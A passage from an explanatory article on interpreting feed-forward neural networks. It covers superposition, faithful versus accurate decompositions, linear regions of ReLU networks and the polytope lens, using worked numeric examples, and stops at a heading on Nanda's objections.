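# Geometric and Multidimensional Decompositions for Interpreting Feed-Forward Neural Networks

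## What a feed-forward network is and what can be decomposed

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a sequence of layers, none of which feeds back into an earlier one. For example, the input might be the pixel values of a photograph and the output a score for each possible label. The network's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that each layer multiplies by and adds. Training sets the weights automatically through many small corrections based on example data, so nobody decides what an individual weight is for. Engineers can therefore write out the complete formula of a trained network and still not know why it labels one photograph a dog and another a boat.

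Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks work internally. Researchers usually start by breaking the network into simpler parts that a person can study one at a time. There is no obvious way to divide a network, and they have done it in quite different ways.

### The formula, and one output by hand

The building block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its standard form as

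output = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the input, a list of numbers, and W₁ is a matrix of weights with one row for each neuron. Each neuron multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row, sums the results and adds its own constant from b₁, the bias. The function σ then acts on each neuron's total separately, W₂ combines the neurons' values into the output, and b₂ adds a constant to each output number. The classic choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The formula needs a nonlinear step like this because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one, so without σ a hundred layers could compute no more than a single layer.

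Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three neurons and one output, and feed it the input (3, 1):

| Neuron | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Bias | Total | After ReLU | Weight in W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If b₂ is zero, the output is 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×2 = 4. The values after the ReLU, here (2, 0, 1), are the neurons' activations.

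Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain the same block. Their attention modules carry information between positions in the text. An MLP then works on each position separately and adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. These MLPs are wide, with 14,336 neurons per layer in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Many newer models, including the Llama 3 family, replace ReLU with a gated function that doesn't switch sharply between on and off, so arguments that rely on exact switching hold only approximately for them.

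### Three spaces to cut

Each input to the small network is a point in a plane, called the input space. At (3, 1), neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. For every input that produces this pattern, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 6, which correctly gives 4 at (3, 1). Dividing the input space by on/off pattern gives regions, and within each region the network acts as one affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

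The activations (2, 0, 1) are also a point in a three-dimensional activation space, and a large set of inputs produces a cloud of such points. Researchers decompose this space into directions, flat subspaces or curved surfaces, hoping that each one corresponds to a feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's nose or a plural subject. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each point from a few directions on a long learned list.

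Finally, the network's thirteen parameters, including biases, form one point in a thirteen-dimensional parameter space. Decomposing this point gives several sets of weights that add up to the original. For instance, W₁ is the sum of two simpler matrices. One reads the difference x₁ − x₂ and writes it to neuron 1 and, with the opposite sign, to neuron 2. The other reads the sum x₁ + x₂ and writes it to neuron 3. Each of these matrices has rank one because it reads one direction and writes one direction.

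### Why single neurons are often poor units

The neuron seems the natural part to study because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes of the hidden layer special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could apply an invertible matrix to everything in it, undo the change in the weights that read from it, and get a network with identical outputs but different coordinates. It therefore makes sense to ask what the seventh neuron means, but little sense to ask the same about the seventh coordinate of the residual stream.

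A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the images that most strongly activate neuron 233 in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are a mix of dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Geva and colleagues later counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

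Most of this evidence comes from people looking at the examples that activate a neuron most and judging whether they are unrelated. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour for both concepts. Finding dog noses and poles among a neuron's top examples does not establish this.

### Superposition

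The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like these is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them along directions that are not perpendicular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses three colours to show how two numbers can carry three features. Each colour gets an arrow in the plane. Red gets (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows have length one and point 120° apart. The reading for a colour is the inner product of a point with that colour's arrow, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If only red is on, at strength 1, the point is (1, 0) and the readings for red, green and blue are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which arises because the arrows are not at right angles.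 A ReLU sets both to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which are exactly the original strengths. The formula for the recovered strengths is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the original strengths, the columns of W are the arrows, and the bias b is zero in this case.

The method depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are on at once. When red and green are both at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the third colour, so the right colours appear at half strength. When red is at 1 and green is at 0.4, green's reading is −0.1, and the ReLU sets it to 0. When all three colours are fully on, their arrows cancel and the point is the same as when no colour is on.

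Such arrangements arise through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31. A ReLU alone would let this positive interference through, but a negative bias pushes it below zero, at some cost to the true reading. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions, because interference in either direction adds to the error and always outweighs the gain from an extra feature.

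High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular arrows. For n arrows of length one in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring sign, is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This bound is 1/2 for three arrows in a plane, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many features can be on together before the ReLU misidentifies them. For well-spread arrows, the number is on the order of √d for the worst combination and up to about d/log n for a random one.

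If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic. The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to more features than neurons, is weaker. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as an unestablished hypothesis, and cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

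Recent experiments also suggest that individual neurons are more useful for interpretation than superposition would lead us to expect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the required set of parts about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's choice of verb form almost perfectly, which is as compact as the sets built from sparse autoencoder features.

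*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. The largest class of groups handles stock phrases such as "each other". One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing these six shifted the model's next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. The shift was only 0.053 when the six were kept along with four general-purpose neurons and all the other neurons in those layers were removed. The general-purpose neurons rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts. Groups of this kind accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Most prompts remain unexplained,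 though the search may have missed some groups.

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. Small sets of neurons do seem to handle some common, precise jobs. Rarer features are more likely to be in superposition, as the deep learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also argues, because they are seldom active at the same time.

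### Accurate is not the same as faithful

A decomposition is accurate if its parts reproduce what was decomposed, exactly or with a small error. Accuracy is separate from faithfulness, which requires that the parts be the ones the network uses.

The split of W₁ into a difference-reading piece and a sum-reading piece adds up exactly, and so does a split by input, in which one piece holds all the weights on x₁ and the other all the weights on x₂. Exact addition therefore gives no reason to prefer either split, but removing pieces (ablation) can. At the input (1, 1), the small network outputs 0. Under the split by sum and difference, removing either piece or both leaves the output at 0. Under the split by input, removing both pieces also leaves it at 0, but removing only one raises it to 1, because the two pieces were cancelling each other.

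*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weights of a small language model into components, builds this distinction into its definitions. Components are "parameter-faithful" if they sum to the network's weights. They are "mechanistically faithful" if, on any input, every subset that includes the components needed for that input still gives the right output. The method also favours splits in which each input needs as few components as possible. By this criterion, the split by sum and difference is better than the split by input, because at (1, 1) it needs no components and the split by input needs both.

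A close approximation can go wrong in a similar way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) took a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). He then trained a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP's map from input to output. On random data, the transcoder found the same two neurons per number. When he made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra unit that fires on that input and outputs the whole memorised answer. The original network has no such unit. Training penalised the number of active units, and the extra unit let the transcoder use one on that input instead of three. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but in a network this small there is no doubt about the true mechanism.

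*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same kind of failure across several layers. In a toy logical network whose computation was known, the transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

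With activations, the trouble can start earlier, because they can contain structure that the rest of the network ignores. In the small network, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) give activations that are far apart, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), but the output is 4 for both. A method that looked only at the activations would correctly detect this difference, even though it has no effect on the output. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls such findings "features of the activations" as opposed to "features of the model". In one of its examples, a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, which shows up in the activations even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a case from a real language model, BERT. Simple classifiers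 can read parts of speech from BERT's activations, but when researchers removed the information those classifiers relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

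## Cutting the input space into linear regions

A sparse autoencoder or a transcoder only approximates a network, and its errors can mislead. Cutting the input space into regions avoids this problem when neurons switch sharply between on and off, because the regions follow directly from the weights rather than from a second trained network. The argument is simplest for neurons that output only 1 or 0.

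### On/off neurons

In *Geometric Decomposition of Feed Forward Neural Networks*, Cattell (2018) studied fully connected classifiers with step activations, where each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. For a first-layer neuron, the input points whose weighted sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). The neuron outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The first layer's hyperplanes cut the input space into convex regions, and each first-layer neuron's output is constant within a region.

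Later layers receive only this list of ones and zeros. Two inputs in the same region produce the same list, so every later neuron responds to them identically and therefore fires on a union of whole regions. For example, if a second-layer neuron gives weight 1 to each of three first-layer neurons and has a threshold of 1/2, it fires when at least one of the three is on. With a threshold of 5/2, it fires only when all three are on. Other weights give other combinations.

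Cattell extends this to any depth by induction. If every neuron in one layer fires on a union of first-layer regions, a neuron in the next layer can only combine those unions, which never splits a region. Later layers therefore add no new boundaries, and a network with one output gives 1 on some of the first-layer regions and 0 on the rest.

The later layers still matter, because a single neuron cannot make every selection. For example, no single neuron can fire only when exactly one of two first-layer neurons is on. The threshold could not be negative, since the neuron must stay off when both inputs are 0, and each weight would have to exceed the threshold. The sum of the weights would then exceed the threshold too, so the neuron would also fire when both inputs are on. Selections can also permanently discard distinctions between regions, since the output neuron cannot separate two regions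 if every neuron in the last hidden layer responds to them in the same way.

The theorem holds only for step activations. Cattell suggests it still supports strong inferences about functions that approximate a step, such as the sigmoid. ReLU does not approximate a step, because its output keeps growing as its input increases.

### How many regions there can be

Hyperplanes make the most regions when they are in general position, so that shifting them slightly does not change the count. Two parallel lines fail this condition. They make three regions, and the slightest rotation of one makes four. For k hyperplanes in general position in n dimensions, the number of regions is

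1 + k + C(k,2) + … + C(k,n)

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k hyperplanes.

In a plane, the formula is easy to check by adding lines one at a time. The earlier lines cut each new line into pieces, one more than the number of earlier lines, and each piece splits one region in two. The first line therefore adds one region, the second adds two, and the twentieth adds twenty, so twenty lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. Twenty on/off neurons have 2²⁰ conceivable patterns, about a million, so nearly all of them never occur on any input. This limit comes from having few input dimensions. With at least as many input dimensions as neurons, all 2ᵏ patterns of k neurons can occur.

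### How ReLU bends the boundaries

A first-layer ReLU neuron also switches at a hyperplane, but when it is on it passes its total to the next layer. Take a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

At (0.2, 0.3) the third neuron is off and y = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. At (0.8, 0.9) all three are on and y = 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.3. The neurons' three lines cut the plane into seven regions, each with its own activation pattern. No input produces the eighth pattern, 001, because it would require x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.

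| Pattern | Inputs | y | Where y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | nowhere |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ | x₁ = 0.5 |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ | x₂ = 0.5 |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.5 |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 |
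| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 |

A second-layer neuron, z = ReLU(y − 0.5), switches on or off where y = 0.5. The last column of the table gives this boundary for each region. One part runs up along x₁ = 0.5 to (0.5, 0), diagonally to (0, 0.5), and then left along x₂ = 0.5. The other part runs from the lower right to (1.5, 0), diagonally to (0, 1.5), and then towards the upper left. The neuron is on between the two parts. The boundary bends exactly where it crosses a first-layer line, because the formula for y changes there. It cuts six of the seven regions in two, making 13 regions in total.

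A step neuron with the same weights and threshold, reading step versions of h₁, h₂ and h₃, would fire on all of regions 100, 010 and 110 and nowhere else. The ReLU neuron splits those regions. The inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) both lie in region 110, but y is 0.2 at the first and 0.6 at the second, so z is on only at the second. Cattell's theorem rules out such splits in step networks. It does not carry over to ReLU networks because a ReLU neuron's output depends on how far an input lies from its line, and later neurons can use that distance to draw boundaries of their own.

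Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines it as the set of all inputs that the earlier layers map onto the neuron's own hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a bent hyperplane can intersect itself or, as in this example, consist of separate parts.

Earlier layers also restrict where later boundaries can go. Throughout region 000 the three activations are zero, so no later neuron can have a boundary there. In region 100 they depend only on x₁, so any later boundary inside it must be vertical. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, analyze this restriction for layers with d inputs and d neurons. Such a layer has 2ᵈ regions, and it flattens all of them into fewer dimensions except the one where every neuron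 is on. They also prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, a network with one hidden layer of this kind can produce only d different decision boundaries, if boundaries that differ only by stretching, rotating and shifting count as the same. The number of regions can therefore greatly overstate how varied a network's behavior can be.

### Layers as max-affine splines

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) generalize this picture in *Mad Max*. A spline is a function made of simple pieces, and a max-affine spline equals the largest of several affine functions at each point. One example is a ReLU neuron, which outputs the larger of 0 and w·x + b. Other examples are the absolute value and max-pooling, a step in image networks that passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. The regions of such a function are determined by which affine function is largest at each point, so they don't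 have to be specified separately.

Each layer of a ReLU network is a set of these splines, but the whole network is usually not max-affine. A maximum of affine functions is always convex, and in the example y rises from 0 to 1 along the diagonal and then falls again. The network is still affine on each region, so its output for any input x has the form

output = A[x]x + B[x]

where the matrix A[x] and the offset B[x] depend on x only through its region. To find them, one multiplies the weight matrices together after setting the rows of all inactive neurons to zero. At (0.8, 0.9) every neuron is on, so A[x] is (1, 0) + (0, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1) and B[x] is 2, which matches the last row of the table. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the form also holds for convolutional and residual networks with such activations.

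In a classifier, each row of A[x] belongs to one class, and the score of that class is the inner product of its row with the input, plus an offset. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the rows templates. For an image classifier, a template has as many entries as the image has pixels, so it can be displayed as a picture. The network does not store the templates. In each region, they are determined by the weights of the neurons that are on. Balestriero and Baraniuk also added a training penalty that pushed the templates of different classes towards right angles to each other, and the networks then classified standard image sets more accurately. This result does not show that a person can read the templates.

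### Finding the regions

Engineers can list a network's linear regions to prove guarantees about its output. The network is affine on each region, so its lowest value on a bounded region occurs at a corner, and checking the corners shows whether the output is positive throughout the region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses this check as one step in proving that a controlled system always returns to its resting state.

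Most methods for listing regions move from one region to the next. Gaines and Bi run any input through the network and record its activation pattern. Given this pattern, each neuron contributes one linear inequality. Together the inequalities define the region, but some are redundant. In region 000 of the example, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 already guarantee that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the third line is not a wall of that region. To test an inequality, the algorithm loosens it slightly and uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to check whether any point that satisfies the other inequalities now exceeds the original limit. If so, the inequality is a wall, and flipping that neuron's entry gives the pattern of the region on the other side. The algorithm adds each new region to a queue and repeats until the queue is empty.

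The test is necessary because regions whose patterns differ in one entry need not be neighbours. In the example, where z is the fourth neuron, the point (0.1, 0.1) has the pattern 1100 and (0.8, 0.9) has the pattern 1110. Their regions lie on opposite sides of the band where z is on, so any path between them crosses z's boundary twice and the third neuron's line once.

This requires solving one linear program per neuron for every region. Yarbrough and colleagues sped up the search by making each region formed by one layer the root of its own tree of smaller regions, so different processors can search different trees without sharing a queue. They report listing regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. Other methods search only part of the input space. *SplineCam* (2023) computes the exact regions within a chosen area, and in a test on an image classifier its running time grew in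 proportion to the size of that area.

### How hard counting is

The number of linear regions depends on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use that are not equivalent, and traces several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. Two of the definitions are based on activation patterns, and the other four on the function that the network computes. The example network, with z as its output, has 13 regions by activation pattern. Seven of these give z = 0 and form two separate areas, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. Merging touching regions that have the same formula leaves 8 regions, and merging all regions that have the same formula leaves 7.

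Counting linear regions is hard under all six definitions. Even with one hidden layer, finding the exact count is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under each of the four function-based definitions.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each assignment of true or false to the formula's variables corresponds to a corner of a cube, and the network outputs zero everywhere except close to the corners that make the formula true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning no assignment makes it true, the network is zero everywhere and has one region. A fast way to detect a second region would therefore also decide whether a formula is satisfiable, a problem with no known fast algorithm. With three or more hidden layers,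 a modified construction gives one region for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 1 + 2ⁿ for a satisfiable one, where n is the number of inputs. Even estimating the number of regions very roughly is therefore NP-hard for these networks.

Deciding whether two ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can confirm in general that a simplified network, whatever decomposition produced it, matches the original on every input.

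These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. Stargalla and colleagues point to evidence that trained networks have fewer regions than they could have, and suggest that faster algorithms might make use of this.

### What the regions of trained networks look like

Gaines and Bi listed every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of random points. The table gives their averages for networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer. The longest route is their estimate of the number of walls one must cross between the two regions furthest apart.

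| Hidden layers | Regions | Average neighbours per region | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 7.32 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 7.72 | 41.1 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 7.82 | 57.7 |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 7.85 | 76.4 |

With step activations, all four networks would have no more than the 2,517 regions of the first layer. The four-layer networks with five inputs had about 5 million regions.

Gaines and Bi also proved that the average number of neighbours is at most twice the number of inputs, here 8, however wide or deep the network is. In the small example, where the limit is 4, regions have 2.6 neighbours on average before z is added and 2.9 after. They proved an upper limit on the longest route too, which does not depend on the number of inputs. This limit is loose, at 17⁴ or 83,521 for the four-layer networks in the table, but the measured routes stayed almost the same when the number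 of inputs changed.

Both limits hold for almost every setting of the weights, including random ones, so we can learn little from them about what a particular ReLU network has learned in training. The set of activation patterns that occur is more specific to a network. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) proved in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that, for networks without biases and almost every setting of the weights, sufficiently small changes to the weights do not change this set.

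Gaines and Bi did find one pattern that depends on data. In networks trained on house prices, handwritten digits and small photographs, regions that contained training examples tended to have more neighbours than the limit on the average. They do not know why this happens or how it relates to the networks' behaviour. Part of the effect may be unrelated to training, because a point is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one, and large regions probably tend to have more walls. They also could not list every region for two of the three networks. The search stopped after 8 million regions, in networks with only 128 neurons, and for both sets of images it covered only the last few layers.

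### Explaining one prediction exactly

Explaining a single prediction does not require the full list. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a method for learned controllers, such as those that steer autonomous vessels. To explain why the network chose an action, the method records the activation pattern, writes down the region's inequalities, and adds the condition that the chosen action scores higher than the others. It then removes the redundant inequalities and gives the rest as the explanation.

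Suppose the example network accepts an input when y is above 0.4 and rejects it otherwise. It accepts (0.2, 0.3) because x₁ and x₂ are both positive and their sum is above 0.4 and at most 1. This explanation is exact, since y = x₁ + x₂ for every input that meets these conditions, and the network accepts them all. Many other explanation methods train a simpler model to imitate the network, but Woods and colleagues object that the simpler model performs worse and may reach its decisions differently.

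To explain why the network did not choose another action, the method first checks whether that action occurs in the same region. If it does, the explanation is the difference between the two scores. For instance, the network rejects (0.8, 0.9) because 2 − x₁ − x₂ is 0.3, which is not above 0.4. Otherwise, the method tries patterns that differ in one entry, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the action is possible. The explanation is then the list of inequalities that differ. An earlier method, PICE, mapped all the regions before it could give exact explanations of this kind. Woods and colleagues' search usually stops much sooner, but in the worst case it also tries every pattern.

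These explanations are exact, but they can include conditions that make no difference to the network's answer. The first explanation in the example requires x₁ + x₂ to be at most 1, yet the network also accepts (0.6, 0.6), which breaks this condition, with y = 0.8. The formula changes at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, but the decision does not. Woods and colleagues call such explanations minimally complete, but they are minimal only as descriptions of the region.

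The second kind of explanation can also omit conditions that matter. The network rejects (−0.5, −0.5), which lies in region 000, where y is always 0. Flipping the first entry leads to region 100, where acceptance is possible, so the method reports that x₁ was not positive. Raising x₁ to 0.1 makes it positive, but the network still rejects the input because x₁ has to exceed 0.4. The search also doesn't always find the nearest region, since the number of differing entries can be smaller than the number of walls in between.

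The local formula is faithful to the network's output, which it matches exactly, but it doesn't show the intermediate steps. In region 110 the example computes x₁ + x₂ with two neurons, but a network with a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), would compute the same thing there. Multiplying the layers into one matrix A[x] removes this difference. The inequalities preserve some information about the steps, since each one comes from a particular neuron, but they are hard to read. A large network can produce thousands of them, and each one usually involves every input. Woods and colleagues concede that explanations of this kind are "arguably not very satisfying", and they have not yet tried them on users.

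Finally, the explanation covers only one of what may be millions of regions. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, grouped the regions' formulas into clusters and found that networks kept much of their accuracy. A network may therefore need far fewer formulas than it has regions, though this does not show whether the regions are meaningful to people.

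### Smooth activations

Exact linear regions depend on ReLU or another piecewise linear activation. Many transformers instead use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). ReLU in effect multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, whereas GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) describes GELU as a smoothed ReLU. A GELU neuron is never exactly on or off, so a GELU network has no exact linear regions.

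GELU approaches ReLU as its input moves away from zero, so how well the regions describe a GELU network depends on how far its neurons' totals are from zero. With GELU in place of ReLU, the example network's output at (0.2, 0.3) is 0.61 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the ReLU network's function unchanged, but changes the GELU network's output to 0.50. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this difference as the loss of ReLU's scale invariance.

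Researchers can still use this geometry with smooth activations in two ways. Balestriero and Baraniuk approximate the activation with many short straight pieces, which gives regions that are exact for the approximation but not for the original network. Researchers can also use the network's derivative at a single input. In a ReLU network, the derivative and the output at one point give the exact formula for the whole region around it, while in a GELU network they give only a tangent, which becomes less accurate with distance and has no boundary where it stops being valid. Gaines and Bi say their results have no immediate implications for networks with smooth activations.

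Linear regions describe the gated MLPs in models such as Llama 3 even less well. Each neuron multiplies its smooth activation by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, so even when the activation's input is large and positive, the neuron's output is approximately a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic rather than affine.

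## Whether the regions carry meaning

A list of millions of regions explains little unless some of them can be grouped. In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed that a network's units of meaning are groups of neighbouring regions rather than neurons or directions. They called this view the polytope lens because linear regions are also called polytopes.

They apply it mainly to hidden layers. The activations entering a layer are the input to the rest of the network, so the later neurons divide the space of those activations into regions, just as a whole network divides its input space. The activation space at the input to one late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 has 40,768 dimensions.

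### Why neighbours might mean the same thing

The activation patterns of two regions that share a wall differ in one neuron. Switching that neuron changes the affine map by a rank-one matrix, which is small if the neuron's weights are not unusually large. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar maps, and a network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby regions. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. They measure nearness by the Hamming distance between activation patterns, which is the number of neurons that are on in one pattern and off in the other.

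The condition on the weights matters. In the three-neuron example, regions 110 and 111 differ only in the third neuron, but their formulas, x₁ + x₂ and 2 − x₁ − x₂, slope in opposite directions. In a layer with thousands of neurons, switching one neuron usually changes the formula far less.

Their other argument is that stretching an activation in a ReLU network may not simply strengthen a feature, because it can push later neurons past their thresholds. If features are directions, an activation's direction should show which feature is present, and its length should show only how strongly. The example network outputs 0.5 at (0.2, 0.3). Multiplying the input by 4 would give 2 in a purely linear network, but here it gives 0, because (0.8, 1.2) lies in region 111, where the output is 0.

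When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the animal as a cheetah. They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and expected region boundaries to mark that range. They also noted that the new label was often related to the original, which supports the view that directions carry meaning.

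### Three predictions

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and grouped them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. Most clusters had a single theme, such as one kind of animal in InceptionV1 or DNA strings in GPT-2 small. They then clustered only the on/off patterns of GPT-2's activations, using Hamming distance. Many of these clusters also made sense. One grouped "http" with "https", and others collected references to figures and tables, or spans of time.

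These clusters are weak evidence for the polytope lens, because they would probably appear even if region boundaries had no special role. Black and colleagues point out that networks compute roughly smooth functions, so any small enough patch of activation space should have one meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, pressed this point in the discussion after publication, saying he found it intuitive that a model places similar examples close together. He would have counted it as strong evidence if the examples' positions along one chosen direction had formed separate clusters with different meanings, but Black and colleagues had clustered whole activation vectors.

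Black and colleagues came closest to Nanda's test with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a set of activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. They used it to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, then checked which clusters lay closest to each one. Under the strong form of the polytope lens, these directions would cross many region boundaries and could change meaning as they did so. Most had a single meaning, however, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. But they looked only at the activations best aligned with each direction, so the directions may be less consistent at weaker alignments.

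The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between the two patterns by the ordinary distance between the two activations, because images of different classes lie further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower for pairs from the same class (t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

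The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, so most of the boundaries between two images have nothing to do with their classes. The measure also misses any boundary that the path between two activations crosses twice. Black and colleagues estimated density along paths between images and found that it tended to be highest partway, where the predicted class was changing, but they describe this trend as relatively weak.

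The third prediction was that, as an activation is stretched or shrunk, the network's label would change where boundaries are dense. This held only in part. Shrinking an activation to zero crossed a dense band of boundaries roughly halfway, in every direction tested, including random ones. But when the researchers stretched activations, the label often changed where there were few boundaries. They concluded that boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

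The predicted label can change without crossing a region boundary, because a region fixes the formula for each class's score but not which score is highest. For example, if two classes score 3 + s and 1 + 2s, where s is the scale, the second overtakes the first at s = 2 without any neuron having to switch on or off.

The untrained network had no dense band, but it was a poor comparison because it converged on the same output for different inputs. Black and colleagues did not establish why, but they suspected batch normalisation, a rescaling step in their version of InceptionV1.

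### Nanda's objections

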